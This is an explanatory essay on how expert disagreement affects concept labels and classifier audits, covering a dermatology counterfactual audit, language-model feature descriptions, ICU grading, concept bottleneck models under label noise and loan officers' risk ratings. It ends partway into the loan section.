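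Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output, showed only that a classifier often focused on the lesion. The maps can't show whether the lesion's darkness or its number of colours matters, because both occupy the same pixels. DeGrave also decided against concept activation vectors, partly because they depend on a single direction inside the network representing a concept well.

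### Two versions of the same mole

The audit uses counterfactual images, which are altered versions of a real image that get a different output from the classifier. For each classifier and each type of image, DeGrave and colleagues trained a generative model that takes an image and a target score. Training penalises it in three ways:

loss = L_real + L_target + 3 × L_return

L_real is high if a second network can detect that the picture is artificial. L_target is high if the classifier's score misses the target. L_return is high if the generative model can't turn the altered picture back into the original, which discourages needless changes. The researchers then set target scores of 0.05 and 0.95 for each image to get a "benign" and a "malignant" version. In one example for Scanoma, the two versions scored 0.08 and 0.94.

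An earlier version of the method could also change features that the classifier ignored. Its second network compared each artificial picture with real images that had a similar score, so the generative model learned to copy anything those images had in common. To show this, the researchers added a red dot to every melanoma image used to train the generative model, but not to the images used to train the classifier. The earlier version added or removed the dot along with the real signs, so an auditor would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on red dots. The revised version, which compares the pictures with real images of every score, did not change the dot.

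The researchers had already influenced the audit at this stage. They lowered the weight on L_return from 100 until they could see the differences between the two versions, and settled on 3. This suits an audit that depends on human eyes, but the audit may miss a classifier's response to very slight changes. The generative model probably also can't easily change the size of a lesion, so the absence of size from a profile is weak evidence that size doesn't matter.

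### Screening the images and choosing the words

Two dermatologists on the research team, each with six years' experience, first checked the pictures for visible faults, such as marks like water droplets. The researchers dropped any picture that either dermatologist rejected, and kept an original image only if its altered versions passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 of 889 clinical photographs, and the researchers used 100 dermoscopic images to match. One strict dermatologist could therefore change the results before anyone had named a concept. For example, white spots were among the main differences for Smart Skin Cancer Detection. If one dermatologist had mistaken them for faults, the researchers would have dropped those images from the audit of every classifier.

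The dermatologists then worked independently through 960 pairs, one for each combination of the 192 images and five classifiers. They didn't know which classifier a pair came from or which version that classifier had scored as malignant. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then recorded every difference they noticed and which image showed more of it. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist about 24 hours.

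The dermatologists each described 100 pairs in free text, whereas the SkinCon labellers started from a fixed concept vocabulary. The team grouped these descriptions into a list of concepts for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new terms. This makes the vocabulary less likely to lack an important concept, as the ChestX-ray14 labels lack medical devices. It also produced long lists of about 45 terms for dermoscopic images and more than 60 for clinical photographs.

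Some of these terms overlap. If the skin around a mole reddens, a dermatologist could record "erythema", a "pinker" background, more red spots or telangiectasia (small visible blood vessels). DeGrave acknowledges that other experts might have grouped the descriptions differently. The team's own wording also changed. The preprint attributes one of Scanoma's false alarms partly to a lack of "prominent skin grooves or reticulation", while the thesis mentions only reticulation, a net-like pattern. The difference matters to a developer because skin grooves can be a clue to a patient's age or to the part of the body.

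A single term can also cover several changes. In the clinical photographs, "darker pigmentation" of the background skin was the second most common difference overall. The term sometimes meant a dark rim that made the lesion look larger, sometimes a deeper shadow, and sometimes darker skin across the whole picture. A developer who read only the term might collect more photographs of dark skin when the classifier was responding to the size of the lesion.

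### From notes to a profile

The researchers turned the notes into a profile for each classifier. For every concept, they calculated how often the dermatologists had recorded more of it in the malignant version and how often in the benign one:

score = number of notes in that direction / (number of pairs × 2 dermatologists)

They called a concept "predominant" in one direction if its score there was more than twice its score in the other. Suppose the dermatologists look at 100 pairs and record more brown spots in the malignant version 60 times and in the benign version 20 times. The scores are 0.30 and 0.10, so brown spots are predominant in malignant versions, and the profile gives their frequency as 30%. If the counts were 60 and 35, brown spots would not be predominant in either direction, and the profile would show the average of the two scores, 24%.

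The rule prevents small differences from looking important when a concept has many notes, but it is much less reliable when there are few. If a concept has 60 notes and each is equally likely to point either way, one direction will be predominant less than 1% of the time. With 10 notes, this happens 34% of the time, because a seven-to-three split is enough. A concept with a single note always has a predominant direction, though the profile would show that the concept is very rare.

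Averaging also hides disagreement. A frequency of 30% can mean that both dermatologists recorded the concept in 30 pairs, or that one recorded it in 60 and the other never did. The dermatologists can even contradict each other without the average showing it. If one records more brown spots in 50 malignant versions and the other records more in 20 benign ones, brown spots still count as predominant in malignant versions under the rule.

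The main results show only ten concepts for each type of image. To choose them, the researchers ranked the concepts by frequency for each classifier and added up the ranks. This favours concepts that are fairly frequent for every classifier over those that are very frequent for only one. Skin grooves were among the most frequent differences for Scanoma and ModelDerm on dermoscopic images but didn't make the overall list. The result also depends on the vocabulary. If the team had merged the four terms for redder skin, the combined concept would have ranked higher than any of them alone.

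Darker pigmentation of the lesion was the clearest finding. The dermatologists recorded it in most pairs for every classifier, and it usually went with a higher melanoma score, just as it would make a dermatologist more suspicious of melanoma. The exception was ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, which were absent from its training data. The classifiers differed more in how they responded to the surrounding skin, where brown spots raised the scores of some and lowered those of others.

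Experts also had to judge whether each concept was a legitimate sign of melanoma. The preprint mentions no established use for any of the background concepts. The thesis makes an exception for brown spots, which can indicate sun damage, and cites evidence that sun-damaged skin is more common around melanomas than around harmless moles. The experts had changed their view of whether the same classifiers were making a mistake.

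### How far the two dermatologists agreed

The kappa values in the main figure measure agreement between each dermatologist and each classifier on which image in a pair looks more like melanoma, not agreement between the dermatologists. Kappa was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, so the dermatologists usually thought the version that ModelDerm classified as benign looked more like melanoma.

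These values are consistent with a wide range of agreement between the dermatologists. If each agreed with a classifier on 80% of pairs, both kappas would be about 0.60, since chance agreement here is about 50%. The dermatologists would then agree with each other on every pair if they disagreed with the classifier on the same 20%, but on only 60% of pairs if they never disagreed with it on the same pair. Agreement about which image looks malignant also doesn't show that they would give the same reasons.

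DeGrave shows the two dermatologists' concept profiles side by side. The dermatologists usually agreed on whether a concept had an effect and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared, so DeGrave warns against comparing the frequencies in detail. The thesis reports no kappa for whether they recorded the same concepts in the same pair.

Dermatologists with matching profiles could have almost any level of agreement. Suppose each dermatologist records an atypical pigment network (an irregular mesh of brown lines) in 30 of 100 pairs, always in the malignant version. Their profiles are then identical in all three columns below.

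| | No pairs in common | Overlap expected by chance | All pairs in common |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both record it | 0 | 9 | 30 |
| Only A records it | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Only B records it | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Neither records it | 40 | 49 | 70 |
| Kappa | −0.43 | 0 | 1 |

The conclusion could still be right if the overlap is low. The network might change in all 100 pairs, with each dermatologist noticing it in a different 30. But they might also be using the term for different patterns, and the classifier could then depend on two separate features that share a name. The profile would be the same in both cases. The team could measure the overlap between the notes without new labelling, because the formula already uses a separate record for each dermatologist, pair and concept.

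A study of other dermatologists gives some idea of how difficult these terms are. Liopyris, Navarrete-Dechent and colleagues (2024), in *Expert Agreement on the Presence and Spatial Localization of Melanocytic Features*, asked 20 experts to mark 31 concepts on 248 dermoscopic images. Five experts saw each image. Leading specialists had chosen the images as good examples, eight for each concept.

| Concept | Raw agreement | Gwet's coefficient |
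| --- | --- | --- |
| Typical pigment network | 86% | 0.83 |
| Atypical pigment network | 70% | 0.58 |
| Delicate pigment network | 48% | −0.03 |
| Broadened pigment network | 38% | −0.19 |
| Any pigment network | 100% | 1.00 |
| Blue-white veil | 80% | 0.76 |

Fleiss' kappa for the concept "atypical network" was −0.06, even though the experts agreed 70% of the time. The published coefficients imply that the experts marked this concept about 83% of the time on its example images, so they would have agreed 72% of the time by chance. Chance agreement is high for very common concepts, as it is for rare ones, and this lowers kappa.

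Experts agreed perfectly once Liopyris and colleagues merged the four kinds of network. As with the merged Gleason terms, though, an audit using the merged label couldn't show whether a classifier responds specifically to an atypical network, which suggests melanoma, or to any network. Experts also struggle with this distinction. In 92 cases, one expert marked an atypical network and another marked a typical one in largely overlapping areas.

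Agreement in the classifier audit could be higher or lower than these figures. Comparing two nearly identical images may make a change in the network easier to spot than judging one image alone. But the altered images weren't chosen as textbook examples, and experts usually agree less on images that weren't.

### Changing the colour directly

DeGrave and colleagues also tested one concept without using concept labels for each image. The dermatologists had often recorded a "pinker" background, so the researchers altered the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and measured how each classifier's output changed.

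They converted each image to a colour system that separates lightness from two colour coordinates, u and v. They applied the same shift to every pixel's u and v coordinates, converted the image back and ran it through the classifier. They varied the direction of the shift to test a full circle of tints, including pink. They chose the size of the shift by eye, so that the change was visible but still plausible.

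As the dermatologists' notes had suggested, pinker images got lower melanoma scores from DeepDerm and higher ones from Scanoma. DeGrave repeated the test with two other colour systems and found a similar pattern. These tests are much stronger evidence than the notes alone because they cover far more images and don't depend on whether anyone noticed the change.

The test also shows that how often a concept appears is a poor measure of its effect. An auditor who ranked the classifiers by how often the dermatologists recorded a difference in pinkness would have put SIIM-ISIC first, at 42% of pairs. But the largest average change in output from any tint was for DeepDerm, whose score fell by 0.17.

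However, the researchers tinted the whole image, including the lesion, whereas the dermatologists had listed pinkness as a property of the background. The test supports the researchers' view that these classifiers respond to lighting or the camera's colour settings, but it doesn't show what would happen if only the surrounding skin turned pink. The researchers had looked at pink because of the dermatologists' notes.

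The researchers couldn't test an atypical pigment network in the same way. A computer can make an image pinker by adding a number to each pixel, but there is no such formula for making a network irregular. Editing the lines would probably also change the lesion's darkness or number of colours, so a change in the score could have several causes. Someone would then have to confirm that the edited image showed an atypical network, which experts can disagree about.

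A mathematical definition isn't always enough, either. To investigate the darker background skin in the clinical photographs, DeGrave changed the brightness of whole images in three ways. The first multiplied the amount of light at each pixel, the second added a constant to each pixel's perceived lightness, and the third multiplied lightness in a newer colour system. The conclusions varied considerably with the method. One likely reason is that the methods change the contrast between a dark lesion and lighter skin by different amounts.

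It is still unclear whether the classifiers were responding to skin tone, lighting or camera settings. The thesis says further studies would have to separate these explanations. The preprint was less cautious and said the darker skin offered insight into how bias against dark skin might arise.

### Names written by machines

Because experts name concepts slowly and use different words for them, developers increasingly ask language models to do it. These models name thousands of internal features, too many for any team of experts to inspect one by one. Someone still has to decide whether the names are right, and experts disagree about that too.

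Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DECODE*, using 16,384 features that a sparse autoencoder had extracted from a language model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. Three other language models described each feature from passages of text that activated it. Three interpretability researchers then used the DECODE software to judge the descriptions. Each researcher assigned a final category to about 100 features by hand, and a simple classifier extended those judgements to the rest.

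| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description fits | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Feature has no coherent pattern | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Description misses a pattern in the wording | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Description misses a shared context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts agreed that about half of the descriptions fit and that most failures came from features without a coherent pattern. They disagreed far more about what the faulty descriptions had missed. Expert 2's total for missed wording was 17 times Expert 1's, a difference of more than 1,000 features. They had put only six and three features in that category by hand, and automation expanded those few judgements into the totals.

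Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.66. The experts differed mainly in how strict they were about accepting a description instead of calling the feature incoherent, which resembles the level noise in medical labels. If the kappas cover only features that both experts labelled by hand, each is based on 16 to 25 features.

Automatic scores could not replace the experts. Kim and colleagues compared different ways of sorting the features against a reference set of 233 features. A rule based only on scores accepted the descriptions of 58% of the features that had no coherent pattern in the reference set. Combining the three experts' labels gave much better results than using any one expert's (an average F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.37 to 0.41). One of the researchers decided the reference labels after reading a language model's reasons, so these results measure agreement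 with that person's judgement rather than an independent truth.

Machine-written names can also influence the experts who check them. DECODE groups similar phrases from the three descriptions to show where the language models agree. One expert read these phrases before looking at the text. For one feature, the expert searched for the idea of "missing", found few matches and rejected the description, but reversed the decision after looking more closely and finding phrases such as "citation omitted". The same expert reversed two other judgements, while the two who read the text first reversed none in this way. With only three experts, this is suggestive at most, but it is a good reason to show experts the evidence before the proposed name. DeGrave and colleagues' dermatologists saw no proposed names during their first 100 pairs.

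Language models with similar training may all miss the same pattern or default to the same familiar word, so asking several of them doesn't remove the risk of a shared omission. Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026), in *Gated Concept Adapters*, used two language models to propose names for concepts that a text classifier had learned without human labels, and a third as referee. They then checked a sample of 100 concepts per task three times. They warn that a generated name can sound convincing when there is little evidence for it, and treat the names only as aids to inspection.

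They therefore tested the concepts separately from their names. For each text, they set the concept values that most supported the prediction to zero and measured how far its probability fell. They compared this with the effect of removing the same number of values at random:

reliance = fall after targeted removal − fall after random removal

As with the colour shift, nobody has to label a concept to run this test. A large difference shows that the classifier uses those values, but not that their names are correct. If a concept named "insult" responded to the word "you", removing it could still lower the classifier's toxicity score, and an auditor might conclude that the classifier recognises insults.

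## What disagreement does to models trained on expert labels

Training a model on expert labels builds the experts' disagreement into the model. Some researchers study this with labels from real experts, which is realistic but usually gives them few cases and no known correct labels to compare against. Others randomly reverse some of the labels in a large dataset. They know exactly how much error they added, but not whether experts make similar errors.

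### Eleven consultants and eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023), 11 intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital each graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record contained six values: heart rate, blood pressure, blood oxygen level, the share of oxygen in the air the patient was breathing, and the doses of adrenaline and noradrenaline, which support blood pressure.

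The consultants' agreement on these cases was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.383. They all had the same six numbers, so they must have disagreed because they weighed the numbers differently, set different thresholds or made mistakes.

The researchers then trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the answers of many decision trees, on each consultant's grades. They ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there. Fleiss' kappa among the models was 0.236. For pairs of models, Cohen's kappa averaged 0.255 and ranged from −0.01 to 0.48, so at least one pair agreed no better than chance.

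The models agreed with each other less than the consultants did, which suggests that the consultants followed different rules. If they had all followed one rule and differed only through slips, training should have smoothed out some of the slips, and the models should have agreed more. The evidence is weak, though, because 60 cases are too few for training to smooth out many slips, and the Bern patients differed from those in Glasgow. The consultants also graded each record only once, so nobody can tell how often they would have contradicted themselves.

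The models also relied on different variables. In classifying a patient as A or not, one consultant's model depended most on noradrenaline, another's depended most on the share of oxygen, and a third gave the two similar weight. An auditor examining how a model defines "stable" would therefore get a different answer for each consultant, and each answer could be an accurate description of that consultant's model.

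Agreement was lower for patients who left intensive care alive (Fleiss' kappa 0.174) than for those who died there (0.267). Both figures count a disagreement between A and B the same as one between A and E. In a second test, with 1,064 patients, the researchers averaged each model's grades over five hours, with A as 1 and E as 5. When only an average above 4 counted as predicting death and only an average of exactly 1 as predicting discharge, kappa for the patients who died was 0.326. With looser cut-offs, 4 or more for death and 3 or less for discharge, it was 0.579. For these patients, the models disagreed less about who was very ill than about how extreme a grade to give. For the discharged patients, the looser cut-offs raised kappa only from 0.211 to 0.294.

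### Majority votes and learnable experts

Developers often train on the majority label, so Sylolypavan and colleagues also built a model from the majority vote of all 11 consultants. It scored 0.254 on the Bern records. To measure how "learnable" each consultant's grades were, they trained a model on four-fifths of the grades and tested it on the rest. These scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.77. When only the consultants who scored above 0.7 voted, the resulting model reached 0.438 on the Bern records, better than almost any single consultant's model. The researchers recommend checking learnability before taking a vote.

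Both results are poor, however. The score, a form of F1, here equals the share of records the model gets right. An A is right for a patient who left alive, an E for a patient who died, and B, C and D are always wrong. Since half the patients left alive, a model that always answered A would score 0.50.

The scoring may also explain much of the gap between the two votes. A vote among 11 people who disagree about which patients should get an E tends to produce few Es, and a model that learns mostly middling grades can't score well on this test. The learnable group also included the two consultants whose models correctly identified the most discharges. The learnable consultants' vote did only slightly better than the vote of all 11 under the looser cut-offs, which give credit for less extreme grades.

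An expert whose labels are easy to learn isn't necessarily a good one. A consultant who graded every patient by noradrenaline alone would be very easy to learn from, while a consultant who weighed all six values in a subtle way might look erratic after 60 cases. Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge that low learnability can reflect more complex rules.

Choosing learnable experts didn't remove the disagreement either. One of them gave 2 of the 60 cases a C and 6 an E, while another gave 22 a C and 1 an E. Kappa between their two models was 0.27, about the average for all pairs. The researchers conclude that such differences may be clinically useful and that any vote, even among learnable experts, can discard them.

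### Random errors in concept labels

The Glasgow models predicted a single grade, whereas a concept bottleneck model depends on many concept labels at once. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when some of those labels are wrong. They used the photographs of 200 bird species, labelled with 112 concepts, and another 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, labelled with 85 concepts. They reversed each yes-or-no label in the training data with a fixed probability, trained models on the result and compared the models' predictions with the original labels.

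| Labels reversed | Bird species correct | Bird concepts correct | Animals correct | Animal concepts correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 74.3% | 96.5% | 86.5% | 78.5% |
| 10% | 57.7% | 93.8% | 85.5% | 78.4% |
| 20% | 50.3% | 91.6% | 82.3% | 78.1% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 89.1% | 77.1% | 77.3% |
| 40% | 4.0% | 85.4% | 41.9% | 75.3% |

The animal models lost much less accuracy than the bird models, probably in part because the collection has about 750 photographs of each animal. The bird models had only about 30 training photographs per species, so random errors had less chance to cancel out. Wrong species labels did little harm compared with wrong concept labels. Errors in the concept labels alone reduced the bird models' accuracy almost as much as errors in both.

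At 40% noise, the bird model still gets 85.4% of concepts right but names only 4% of species correctly. The concept average is misleading because any one bird lacks most of the concepts. If a species has 20 of the 112 concepts, a model that answers "absent" to everything is still right about the other 92, or 82%, even though it gives every bird the same description.

Park and colleagues found that the errors were concentrated in the 23% of concepts whose accuracy fell by more than the average. At 40% noise, the model's accuracy was 39.6% on these concepts and 98.6% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the species prediction were all in this less accurate group.

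An accuracy of 39.6% on a yes-or-no question is worse than tossing a coin. Park and colleagues suspect that the vulnerable concepts have more ambiguous meanings, but rarity could produce the same result. Take a concept that is present in 10% of photographs. After 40% of labels have been reversed, the share labelled "present" is

0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.42

Only 0.06 of that 0.42 is correct, so 86% of the "present" labels are false. A model that can't learn the concept from such labels does best by always answering "absent", which is wrong for exactly the species that have the concept.

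An audit that used these labels would also fail. Their positive predictive value is 0.06 / 0.42 = 0.14 and their negative predictive value is 0.54 / 0.58 = 0.93, so a true gap of 20 points in a model's error rate would appear as about 1.5 points. The shrinkage formula applies here because the label errors are random.

### How the training method changes the damage

The collapse to 4% also depends on how developers train the model. The table above is for models whose concept and decision predictors were trained separately. Park and colleagues repeated the bird experiment with the two other methods that Koh and colleagues introduced. These are the results at 40% noise.

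| Training method | Species correct | Concepts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both parts separately | 4.0% | 85.4% |
| Decision predictor on the predicted concepts | 6.1% | 85.4% |
| Both parts together | 50.1% | 57.3% |

Joint training rewards any concept score that helps identify the species, whether or not the score matches the concept. The model therefore keeps much of its species accuracy, but its concept scores become little better than guesses. A developer who compared only species accuracy would choose this model, although its explanations are the least reliable of the three.

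Noise also changes which concepts the decision depends on. For one sparrow, the model trained on clean labels gave the most weight to features such as a grey back and white upperparts. At 20% noise, the order of the main concepts was mostly the same. At 40%, the grey back had almost no weight and irrelevant concepts had gained a lot. An auditor reading these weights would correctly report what the model uses but learn little about how to recognise the sparrow.

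### Correcting a model that learned from bad labels

The usual argument for concept bottleneck models is that a person can correct their mistakes, but correction works less well when the models were trained on noisy labels. Park and colleagues tested this by replacing all 112 predicted concepts with the original labels. Species accuracy was then 99.8% for the model trained on clean labels, 95.7% for the one trained with 20% noise, and 53.1% for the one trained with 40% noise. Replacing the concepts doesn't fix the decision predictor, which also learned from the noisy labels and still makes errors when given the correct concepts.

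Even the 99.8% figure overstates how well the method works. The original labels are the species-level votes, so every photograph of a species has the same list of concepts, and a complete list is almost enough to identify the species. People looking at one photograph can't supply such a list.

Correcting all 112 concepts by hand is impractical, but a reviewer can start with those whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. At 20% noise, five corrections chosen this way raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 71.2%, compared with 56.2% for five chosen at random. At 40% noise, ten corrections chosen the same way raised it only from 4.0% to 10.7%. The method also misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. A model that has learned to overlook redness on dark skin may give it a probability near zero, so the reviewer would not be prompted to check it.

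Park and colleagues also tried to make training itself more robust, with a method called sharpness-aware minimisation. Ordinary training looks for weights w that give a low loss. This method looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly:

minimise over w: the largest value of loss(w + ε), for any change ε no larger than ρ

The method aims to avoid solutions that depend on finely tuned weights, which a model may need to fit individual wrong labels. Species accuracy rose from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% label noise and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. The largest gain in percentage points came with clean labels, where accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.0%, so the method seems to improve training in general rather than correct specifically for label errors.

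The researchers also entered wrong corrections on purpose. A few of these reduced performance only slightly in models trained on clean labels, but much more in models trained on noisy labels. A mistaken expert can therefore most easily harm the models that most need correcting.

### When the person correcting the model is unsure

Earlier work on interventions mostly assumed that the person correcting the model is certain and right. Collins and colleagues were the first to study people who are unsure. They began by simulating people who gave probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, using handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Corrections became much less useful, even when the added uncertainty was low. Training on uncertain labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

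Real doubt is harder to enter into a model. The people who labelled the bird photographs marked their answers as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". Collins and colleagues had to turn "probably" into a number, and their choice sometimes changed the species accuracy dramatically. They also had to decide what each person was unsure about. Someone who hesitates between a dagger-shaped and a pointed beak may be certain that the beak isn't rounded. When the researchers spread the doubt over every possible shape, the corrections became less useful, probably because the model received doubts that the person didn't have.

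In one study, 89 people each looked at two photographs of birds and rated 28 groups of concepts, such as wing colour or beak shape, giving a probability for each option they found plausible. This produced 4,984 ratings. Models trained only on labels that expressed no uncertainty performed badly when given these answers as corrections, and training on uncertain labels only partly solved the problem. Some corrections changed a wrong species prediction to a right one, but others changed a right prediction to a wrong one.

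The participants' probabilities were also too extreme, tending to be too low for unlikely options, often zero, and too high for likely ones. Collins and colleagues judged this by comparing the probabilities with the species-level labels, which are imperfect. The participants were online workers, and the researchers had deliberately included many photographs that the models got wrong. Clinicians working in their own field might do better, but they would still have the problem of turning "probably" into a number.

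A confident and correct answer can also fail. Saralajew and colleagues warn that a "curved beak" score may partly reflect the species as a whole. If it does, the decision predictor learns to treat the score as evidence of the species, and a person who looks only at the beak enters a value with a different meaning. The researchers didn't test interventions, but when they hid the relevant part of the bird, the concept scores of a widely used relative of the concept bottleneck model hardly changed.

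### Checking one answer against the others

People who are certain can also be wrong. A recent attempt to deal with this comes from Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a different author from the Park of the noise experiments. In an ordinary bottleneck model, correcting one concept leaves the others unchanged. The new model has a number of hidden classes, each of which stands for a typical combination of concepts, such as a bird that is black all over. A correction changes the probability of each class, and this changes the predictions for all the other concepts:

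new weight of class k ∝ old weight of class k × probability of the person's answer in class k

Suppose a model assigns equal probability to two classes, dark birds and pale birds. A black crown appears in 90% of dark birds and 10% of pale ones. If a person says the crown is black and the model treats that answer as certain, the probability of "dark" rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

The model can also allow for mistakes. If people answer wrongly 20% of the time, they will say "black crown" for 74% of dark birds (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) and 26% of pale ones. The same answer now raises the weight of "dark" only to 0.74. If the person then says that the throat and belly aren't black, and those concepts have the same probabilities, these two answers outweigh the first, which was probably a mistake, and the weight falls to 0.26.

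In a supplementary test, simulated users gave wrong answers 10% or 20% of the time. The table shows the share of bird species named correctly at the 20% error rate, averaged over the whole sequence of corrections. The stochastic model is an earlier design that also lets one correction affect other concepts.

| Model | Trusts every answer | Allows for 20% errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts | 83.0% | 75.5% |
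| Stochastic bottleneck | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Latent-class bottleneck | 82.3% | 93.7% |

The latent-class model performs far better than the alternatives when it allows for errors, but no better when it treats every answer as correct. On small photographs of animals and vehicles, its lead was much smaller: it scored 78.5%, and the best alternative scored 76.9%.

Park gave the model the exact error rate, which a hospital would have to estimate, and made the errors independent. But real mistakes often have a common cause. If a pale bird is standing in shadow, a person may call its crown, throat and belly all black. In the example above, these three mistakes would raise the weight of "dark" to 0.96, even though the model allows for errors, because mistakes that fit together look like strong evidence.

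### How closely random errors resemble disagreement

The noise levels in these experiments are easier to judge as kappa values. Suppose two experts each get a share γ of labels wrong, at random and independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − γ)² + γ². For a concept that is present in half of all cases, chance agreement is 0.5, and the formula simplifies to

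kappa = (1 − 2γ)²

| Labels each expert gets wrong | Kappa, concept in half of cases | Kappa, concept in 10% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The results at 40% noise therefore correspond to experts who hardly agree. In the medical studies, only the terms with the lowest agreement come close to this, such as the Gleason sub-explanations with kappas of 0.02 and 0.03. Kappas between 0.4 and 0.7, which are common in radiology and pathology, correspond to error rates of about 10% to 20% for frequent concepts and less for rare ones. Even at 10% noise, the bird model lost 17 points of species accuracy.

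Unlike random errors, real disagreement is concentrated in difficult cases. If dermatologists disagree about 10% of moles, all of them borderline, the clear examples keep their correct labels and a model can still learn from them. Random errors affect clear examples too, so simulating disagreement with them probably overstates the loss of accuracy. Disagreement also varies by term. Among the nine Gleason explanations, kappa ranged from 0.145 to 0.710, whereas the experiments gave every concept the same error rate. Finally, disagreement depends on who does the labeling, as the Glasgow consultants show. Random errors cancel out as developers collect more data, but a consultant who always sets a higher threshold for an E than others do will still do so after 10,000 cases.

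Park and colleagues describe independent errors as a starting point. They also tried more structured errors, either confining them to groups of related concepts, such as wing colours, or reversing the labels of neighbouring concepts together. The results were broadly similar, though concept accuracy fell slightly more at high noise than it did with independent errors. But neither kind of error depended on how difficult the photograph was or who had labelled it.

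Another of their experiments comes closer to a consistent difference of opinion. They asked ChatGPT which of the 112 concepts each bird species has and trained a model on its answers. The similarity between these labels and the human ones was only 21.8%, yet the model named 68.5% of species correctly, compared with 74.3% for a model trained on the human labels. Randomly reversing 10% of the labels had reduced accuracy to 57.7%. ChatGPT's labels were the same for every photograph of a species, so the model could use even wrong labels to tell species apart. Consistent disagreement can therefore change what a model's concepts mean while doing little harm to its accuracy.

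The supposedly clean bird labels already contain errors of this kind. They differ from the labels for individual photographs in about 18% of cases, and Saralajew and colleagues found that the mismatch is worst for details such as wings and tails, which are often out of view. The experiments count these labels as having 0% noise, although the mismatch is nearly as large as the 20% noise level. Models trained on them still named 74.3% of species correctly.

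### One name with several meanings

Hospitals that train a model together may use the same term in different ways. In *Federated Concept-Based Models*, Fenoglio, Casanova and colleagues (2026) simulated this for federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their data. They chose some of the concepts and, for each, swapped between 30% and 100% of the labels at some of the institutions. At 100%, an institution uses "present" for what the others call "absent".

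Accuracy hardly changed when 30% of concepts and 30% of institutions were affected, even when every selected label was swapped. It fell visibly when both figures rose to 60%, most on a small simulated benchmark. The decline was more gradual on chest X-rays, where the concept labels came from another AI model.

Much of this difference probably comes from which meaning is in the majority. When 30% of institutions reverse a term, most still use the original meaning, but when 60% do, the reversed meaning is more common and the shared model may learn it. The test counts this as an error because it treats the original meaning as correct, but when real hospitals disagree about a term, there is no original meaning to use as the standard.

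The stable result in the milder test is an average over all predictions, and the test left most concepts unchanged, so the average could hide errors on the rest. A hospital that uses a term in the minority sense could receive a model that uses it in the majority sense. Auditors who checked that model against the pooled labels would find high accuracy, but clinicians at the hospital would misread its explanations.

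The final prediction may not reveal such a problem. In a separate experiment, Fenoglio and colleagues reversed 60% of all concept labels at random. On the small simulated benchmark, one model's concept accuracy fell from 91.0% to 16.1%, while its accuracy on the main task stayed at 81.3%. When more than half the labels are wrong, a model that learns them well learns the opposite of each concept, but its decision predictor can adapt to the reversed scores and still give the right answer. The main-task accuracy of a different type of model fell from 81.0% to 64.1%.

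Many methods for cleaning up labels would treat a minority's definition of a concept as a mistake. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement in language processing, traces these methods to one that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. Their method assumes that every case has a single, hidden true label, and it estimates those labels together with each annotator's error rates. If two of the Glasgow consultants applied a stricter definition of E than the other nine, such a method would probably rate the two as unreliable.

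*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) uses information about annotators' backgrounds to remove careless labels while preserving systematic disagreement between groups. In tests on simulated data, it recovered the true labels better than traditional methods when the groups really disagreed. However, the method requires knowing which groups matter. The Glasgow consultants all did the same job at the same hospital, and the data didn't record seniority, so there was no obvious way to divide them.

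## Loan officers and judgements of credit risk

Lenders use concepts such as "stable income" and "high credit risk" to decide who gets a loan, and auditors can use the same concepts to examine a model that makes those decisions. No published study appears to have measured how well loan officers agree when they label these concepts for an audit. The indirect evidence comes from overall risk ratings, lending decisions and banks' estimates of default, which show that lenders disagree about the same borrower but seldom show which concept caused the disagreement.

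Loan officers may think about applications in similar terms. Rad, Wahlberg and Öhman (2013) studied 75 lending officers and found that they thought in relatively similar ways. The two main dimensions in their thinking were how demanding an assessment is and whether it rests on hard information, such as accounts, or soft information, such as an impression of the owner. But the officers all worked under one bank's credit policy, and people who use the same terms can still disagree about which borrowers those terms fit.

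### Officers who rated the same files

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2013), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, asked 206 loan officers from Indian banks to judge real applications for small business loans. Each file held the information the original lender had, including a balance sheet and a report on a visit to the business. The officers scored each applicant on 15 criteria, which gave a rating from 0 (risky) to 100 (safe), and then approved or refused the loan. They made 14,675 evaluations of up to 676 files, an average of at least 22 per file.

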